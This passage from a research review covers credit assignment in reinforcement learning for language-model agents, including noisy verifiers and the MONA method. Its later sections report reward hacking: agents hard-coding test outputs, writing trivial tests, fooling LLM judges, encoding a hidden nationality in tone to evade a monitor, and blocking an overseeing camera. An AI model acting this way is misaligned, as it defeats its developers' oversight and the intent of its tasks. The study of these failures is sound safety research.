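Without step-level credit, the success rate was 85.9%, about 13 points above the GRPO figure in the first table. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point gain over GRPO therefore came from something other than step-level credit, such as longer training or picking the best checkpoint. Step-level credit added 7 points in the equal mix, and the variable mix added 4 more. The drop after shuffling is good evidence that it matters which steps get the credit, although there was only one GACA training run for each model size.

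Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between their method and the baseline, and another 21 did so partly. Just 10 repeated the training to see how much results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. However, 39 isolated the effect of the credit method by testing what happened when they removed or changed it. About half reported how much extra computing it needed.

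According to Zhang, the attempts used to test current methods are also short, at 5 to 30 turns, fewer than many software repairs take.

### Is the final result enough?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the main evidence for the view that developers don't need these methods. DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers, using GRPO's uniform credit, and the model became one of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning for language models. The paper also describes two failed attempts to assign credit more finely.

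One method used process reward models, which score each step. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons for dropping them: steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also found that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model learns to get high scores without solving the problem. Retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the process.

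DeepSeek modeled its other attempt on AlphaZero. The developers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, ran Monte Carlo tree search over them, and trained the policy and a value model on the results. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and the value model that guided the search was hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that search could improve answers with a pretrained value model, but that getting a model to repeatedly improve itself through search was still "a significant challenge".

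Both failures date from the early stages of one project, and later work has been more successful. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and attributes the gains to both the search and the finer credit assignment. It also found that training on the model's most confident wrong answers worked better than training on random wrong answers, by 0.86 points on average.

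DeepSeek's objection to learned scorers also doesn't apply to every method. VinePPO, GiGPO and GraphHCA calculate credit from the final results of actual attempts, so there is no separate scorer to fool. The objection applies partly to critics, whose errors can misdirect credit, though in PPO the reward still comes from the verifier.

Advocates of finer credit argue that results from reasoning models don't carry over well to agents, because a reasoning model writes its solution in one long turn without interacting with an environment. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* reports that rewarding individual turns made 7-billion-parameter search agents train faster and more stably and answer more accurately. But the added rewards give the learner new information about what the designer wants, so this doesn't show that dividing up credit for the final outcome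 would have worked as well. Golubev and colleagues' software agent also learned from uniform credit over dozens of turns.

With a fixed budget, a developer can run more attempts and give each one crude credit, or run fewer and judge their steps more carefully. Zhang, whose survey covers papers up to July 2026, found no systematic answer about which to choose, but guessed that judging steps carefully becomes the better option as tasks get longer.

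In November, Wei and colleagues reported an agent experiment in which GRPO caught up with PPO, which supports the claim that enough attempts make up for crude credit assignment. To catch up, GRPO needed 2,048 attempts per update, or about 410,000 over the whole run, on tasks of fewer than 30 turns. In the control tasks, the number of attempts needed rose steeply with the length of the episode.

This also helps explain why recent papers disagreed. VAPO and SAO, two of the methods that reintroduced critics, used 512 and 128 attempts per update. In Wei and colleagues' agent experiment, training with a critic worked better at both sizes. A laboratory that uses much larger batches may see no benefit from a critic on the same task.

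Large batches are affordable when each attempt costs a few cents, but at METR's limit of $10,000 per attempt, a single update with 2,048 attempts could cost about $20 million.

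## What happens when the final result is late, noisy or partial?

A larger batch or a better critic helps only if the final result is worth learning from. In Go, the result is immediate, exact and complete. An agent's result may arrive weeks after the attempt, be wrong, or cover only part of what the developer wanted. Extra attempts can make up for random errors, though they require more computation. They don't help with systematic errors, which a learner that assigns credit well can exploit more thoroughly than one that assigns it badly.

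### Results that take weeks

Suppose an agent redesigns web pages, and its developer cares how many visitors return six months later. Golubev and colleagues' software agent needed a little over 100 rounds of training, each starting from the policy the previous round produced. Even if each round waited only four weeks for its results, 100 rounds would take nearly eight years.

If the developer lets the agent keep changing while the results come in, each result will reflect a policy that the agent no longer has. Data that was only hours old made OpenAI Five's updates worse. The training code in *CUA-Gym* (2026), for agents that operate a desktop computer, leaves out any message that an outdated version of the policy wrote. If results took weeks, that rule would leave almost nothing to train on.

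The usual way around a delay is to predict the late result from earlier measurements, which medical researchers call surrogates. A cancer trial may measure tumor size because survival takes years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one number. If S stands for the early measurements, X for what the researcher knew beforehand, and Y for the long-term outcome, the index is

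index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researcher estimates this formula from older records that contain both S and Y. A new experiment then has to run only long enough to observe S. Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes raise the graduation rate. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

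Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California with nine years of employment records. They treated one location as the new experiment, hid its long-term results, and built the index from three others. Using only the first six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the program's actual long-term effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller, because the index leaves out much of what happened to people later for unrelated reasons. TD errors are less noisy than final results for the same reason.

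The surrogate index is in effect a value function, since it gives the expected final outcome from the situation a person has reached. It also needs much the same assumption. Once the researcher knows S and X, knowing whether a person received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction of Y. In reinforcement learning terms, the state has to include everything about the past that matters. If smaller classes also build skills that tests don't measure, and those skills raise graduation rates, the index will miss that part of the benefit. The two sets of data can't reveal the problem, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome. (The method also assumes that the treatment groups were comparable to begin with, which randomization ensures, and that the older records still apply to the new experiment.)

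A hidden cause can also affect both the early measure and the final result. For example, people with a lot of free time use a website heavily and also tend to stay with it for years, so estimates from older records of how much extra use increases loyalty are too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how, in such cases, a change can raise short-term use but drive people away in the long run, which is called the surrogate paradox.

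Such reversals are rare in practice, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collected the experience of experts from 15 online platforms. But Facebook saw one when it switched off some of its ranking terms for content quality, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group.

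These cases matter more for a learning agent than for a company reviewing its own ideas. The platforms tested only changes that their employees thought worth testing. An agent trained on a surrogate searches for anything that raises the surrogate, and would likely find tactics such as clickbait.

A good surrogate can still be useful despite its errors. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions at Netflix based on a surrogate index from two weeks of results with decisions based on two months of results. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed the two-month test, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed the two-month test. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find as many good changes, but it could run about four in a row in the time one two-month test takes.

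The choice of surrogate matters too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), policies trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy, but a surrogate index recovered the treatment's effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, if only to check the surrogate. Checking a critic likewise requires some episodes that run to the end.

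### Attempts that run out of time

If a time limit stops an attempt, the final result may never arrive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits used only for training.

If the time limit is part of the task, running out of time is a real ending, and the learner needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, an agent can wait with no penalty or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every further step. It should jump at the last moment, which it can't learn to do unless it can observe the remaining time.

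If the limit exists only to make training convenient, treating it as an ending teaches the learner that nothing good could have come later. Pardo and colleagues instead use the value function to fill in the missing part:

target for V(s) = r, if the task itself ended

target for V(s) = r + γV(s′), if the task went on or the clock stopped it

With this rule, a simulated hopping robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Current software makes the same distinction. In *rl-triton* (2026), the next value is zero after a real ending, while an interrupted episode uses an estimate of how it would have continued.

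GRPO has no value function to supply that estimate. Developers who use it usually score a cut-off attempt as a failure or mask it, which gives it neither credit nor blame. Results are mixed on which is better. *DAPO* (2025) reports that masking raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 36, because sound reasoning was no longer penalized just for being long. *Part I* (2025) found a substantial benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000, where more of the cut-off answers were stuck in repetition.

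In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), masking lowered overall accuracy. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of the answers were cut off at first. When the developers masked those answers and left them out of the group average, the finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the limit. A wrong answer received a penalty and an unfinished one didn't, so on a hard problem the model could avoid the penalty by not finishing. When the developers later allowed 32,000 tokens, the masked version was no more accurate than one trained with cut-off answers scored as failures. The version trained without masking had also learned to give shorter answers.

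Masking can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts were long. Masking them left too few attempts with different results in each group, so the model stopped learning. Raising the length limit fixed the problem.

Pardo and colleagues' rule helps explain the disagreement. Under this rule, a cut-off attempt should get credit according to its chance of succeeding if it had continued. Sound reasoning that needed another thousand tokens may have had a high chance, so scoring it as a failure is a mistake. Penalizing an attempt stuck in a loop, like those that Golubev and colleagues were reluctant to discard, is correct because its chance of succeeding was close to zero.

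### Random errors by the verifier

A verifier can accept a wrong result (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let a be the share of wrong results it accepts, b the share of correct results it rejects, and p the true success rate. The measured success rate is then

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to language-model training. If an action raises the true success rate by δ, the measured rate rises by only (1 − a − b)δ. By the earlier formula, n = 2/δ², the number of attempts needed near a 50% success rate grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − a − b)². With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this factor is 1/0.49, so roughly twice as many attempts are needed.

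The damage can be much greater when success is rare. The table shows how many attempts the learner needs, with and without an action, to detect that the action makes success a tenth more likely. It uses the same two-standard-error test as before.

| Verifier | From 50% to 55% | From 1% to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 800 | 79,000 |
| Rejects 20% of correct results | 1,200 | 99,000 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong results | 980 | 960,000 |
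| Both | 1,600 | 1.6 million |

If only 1% of attempts succeed and a verifier accepts even 10% of the failures, more than nine in ten of the attempts it accepts are failures. On hard tasks, a strict verifier that rejects some good work is therefore much less harmful than a lenient one.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces the verifier's score R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − a)/(1 − a − b)

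With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. But the formula magnifies the noise as much as the signal, so it can't reduce the number of attempts needed. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group would also cancel the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues skip that step. Their second correction gives a pass +b and a failure −(1 − b), which is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 1 − b.

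With random errors added at these rates, both corrections beat ordinary GRPO and nearly matched training with a perfect verifier. Neither correction adds information about which answers were right, so some of the gain may come from replacing GRPO's way of calculating credit rather than from handling the errors.

Some errors in the final result have little effect on learning. When the Skywork developers added problems whose reference answers might be wrong, the model learned only slightly more slowly at first. This is probably because a wrong reference answer usually makes every attempt fail. When all the attempts in a group get the same result, the group has no effect on training, so it wastes computation but doesn't teach the model anything false.

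Some of an agent's failures come from its environment. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) removes failed attempts from training, or gives them a neutral score, if a tool timed out or a server returned an error. This is sensible as long as the agent can't cause such errors itself. If it can, it could avoid a penalty by causing one, like the model that ran out of tokens.

### Errors the model can learn to cause

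A systematic error depends on something the model controls. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. If a judge normally accepts 10% of wrong answers, that opening raises the chance of acceptance by at least 25 percentage points on a problem the model can't solve. An effect of that size could be detected in about 32 attempts with the opening and 32 without, and further attempts would only strengthen the model's habit of using it.

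Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule-based checker and with a small language model as the judge. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 25.2 | 45.2 | 12.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 41.1 | 50.8 | 15.9 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 8.7 |

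The judge did worse than the rule-based checker for every model. Rule-based checkers also make many mistakes, but these are mostly false negatives, which do less damage than false positives. In one dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a checker marked wrong were correct.

The same flawed judge improved all three Qwen models but made the Llama model worse than before training. The Qwen models may have needed only a change of style, which is how Morris and colleagues explained their 13-parameter result. If so, almost any reward that encourages the right style could raise their scores, even if it often accepts wrong answers. Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the models differ in other ways. Still, the difference in results is a good reason not to trust a reward just because it worked on one family of models.

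In another experiment, the verifier rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 20.3 to 17.6. The two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9, even though both assume constant error rates. It isn't obvious why ordinary GRPO lowered the score, since learning to prefer an accepted format shouldn't make a model worse at mathematics.

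### Rewarding the setup for an exploit

Even a verifier that makes no errors can test only part of what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how agents exploit this gap, which is called reward hacking. Some pass unit tests by writing the expected outputs directly into the code or copying a reference solution. Others call a search tool because the task requires it, then ignore the results and guess. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that learning to reward hack during training can, under some conditions, also make agents more deceptive or lead them to sabotage their work.

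*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can write very easy ones and then pass them with poor code.

Writing easy tests plays the same role here as picking up the key in the key-and-door problem. A method that correctly assigns credit will reinforce it, because it raised the expected reward. Improving credit assignment over long delays can therefore make an agent learn long exploits more reliably.

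### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest value of

r(s,a) + V(s′)

where V(s′) is the reward the agent expects to collect later. MONA removes that term and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only when the preparation makes sense to the overseer. For example, if the agent writes easy tests, it gets no reward at that step for the later exploit they make possible.

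Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests and received a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Then it wrote code and received a reward if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

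In the loan task, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal the nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances as healthy and an otherwise identical English applicant's as precarious. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's didn't. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

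The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still used tone instead.

In the third environment, a small grid, the agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The camera ends the episode after the first box, but an agent that blocks its view can push in a second box and collect another reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

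Both methods received the same rewards in each of the three comparisons, so stopping later rewards from reaching earlier steps prevented the exploits. But the grid agent's overseer was unrealistically good, because its approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved correctly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task, and with enough steps the exploit returned. Even with a lot of noise, though, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without the exploit.

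Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to block the camera or do the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

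MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs in the second step. The agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, too. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

### Judging the steps or the result

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea of supervising a model's steps to Uesato and colleagues (2022), who proposed giving feedback on the process as well as the final answer, and to later work by Lightman and colleagues. The safety argument is that feedback on the result alone leaves the steps before it unchecked, so a model can reach an acceptable result by unacceptable means.

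In the MONA experiments, however, the ordinary models also received a reward for each step and still learned multi-step exploits, because each step got credit for later rewards as well. Every added reward also gives the policy something else to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

Judging steps accurately can also conflict with judging them safely. Zhang argues that scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges are only proxies for credit until someone checks them against what happens when the task continues. Farquhar and colleagues found that training on such continuations can undo MONA's protection. In the loan task, they based the approval on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, which read each summary and finished the episode. The model in training once again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries,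 and the frozen copy used it in its decisions.

VinePPO and Math-Shepherd also judge each step by how its continuations turn out. This makes their credit more accurate, but it means they can also reward steps that set up an exploit. A developer could use continuations to audit an overseer without training on the results, but repeatedly adjusting the overseer until its judgments matched those results would bring the method closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

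Farquhar and colleagues consider helping the overseer by letting a prediction market estimate how useful each action will be, but this carries a similar risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

The main objection to relying on an overseer's foresight is that some good steps look bad until the result is known. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Backgammon is an even clearer case. An overseer who shared the experts' old opinion about opening moves would have penalized TD-Gammon for playing better ones.

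In both games, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the result is only a partial measure, a surprising strategy that scores well may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA is meant to avoid the exploits, but it also rules out the discoveries. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged this a bad trade for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.
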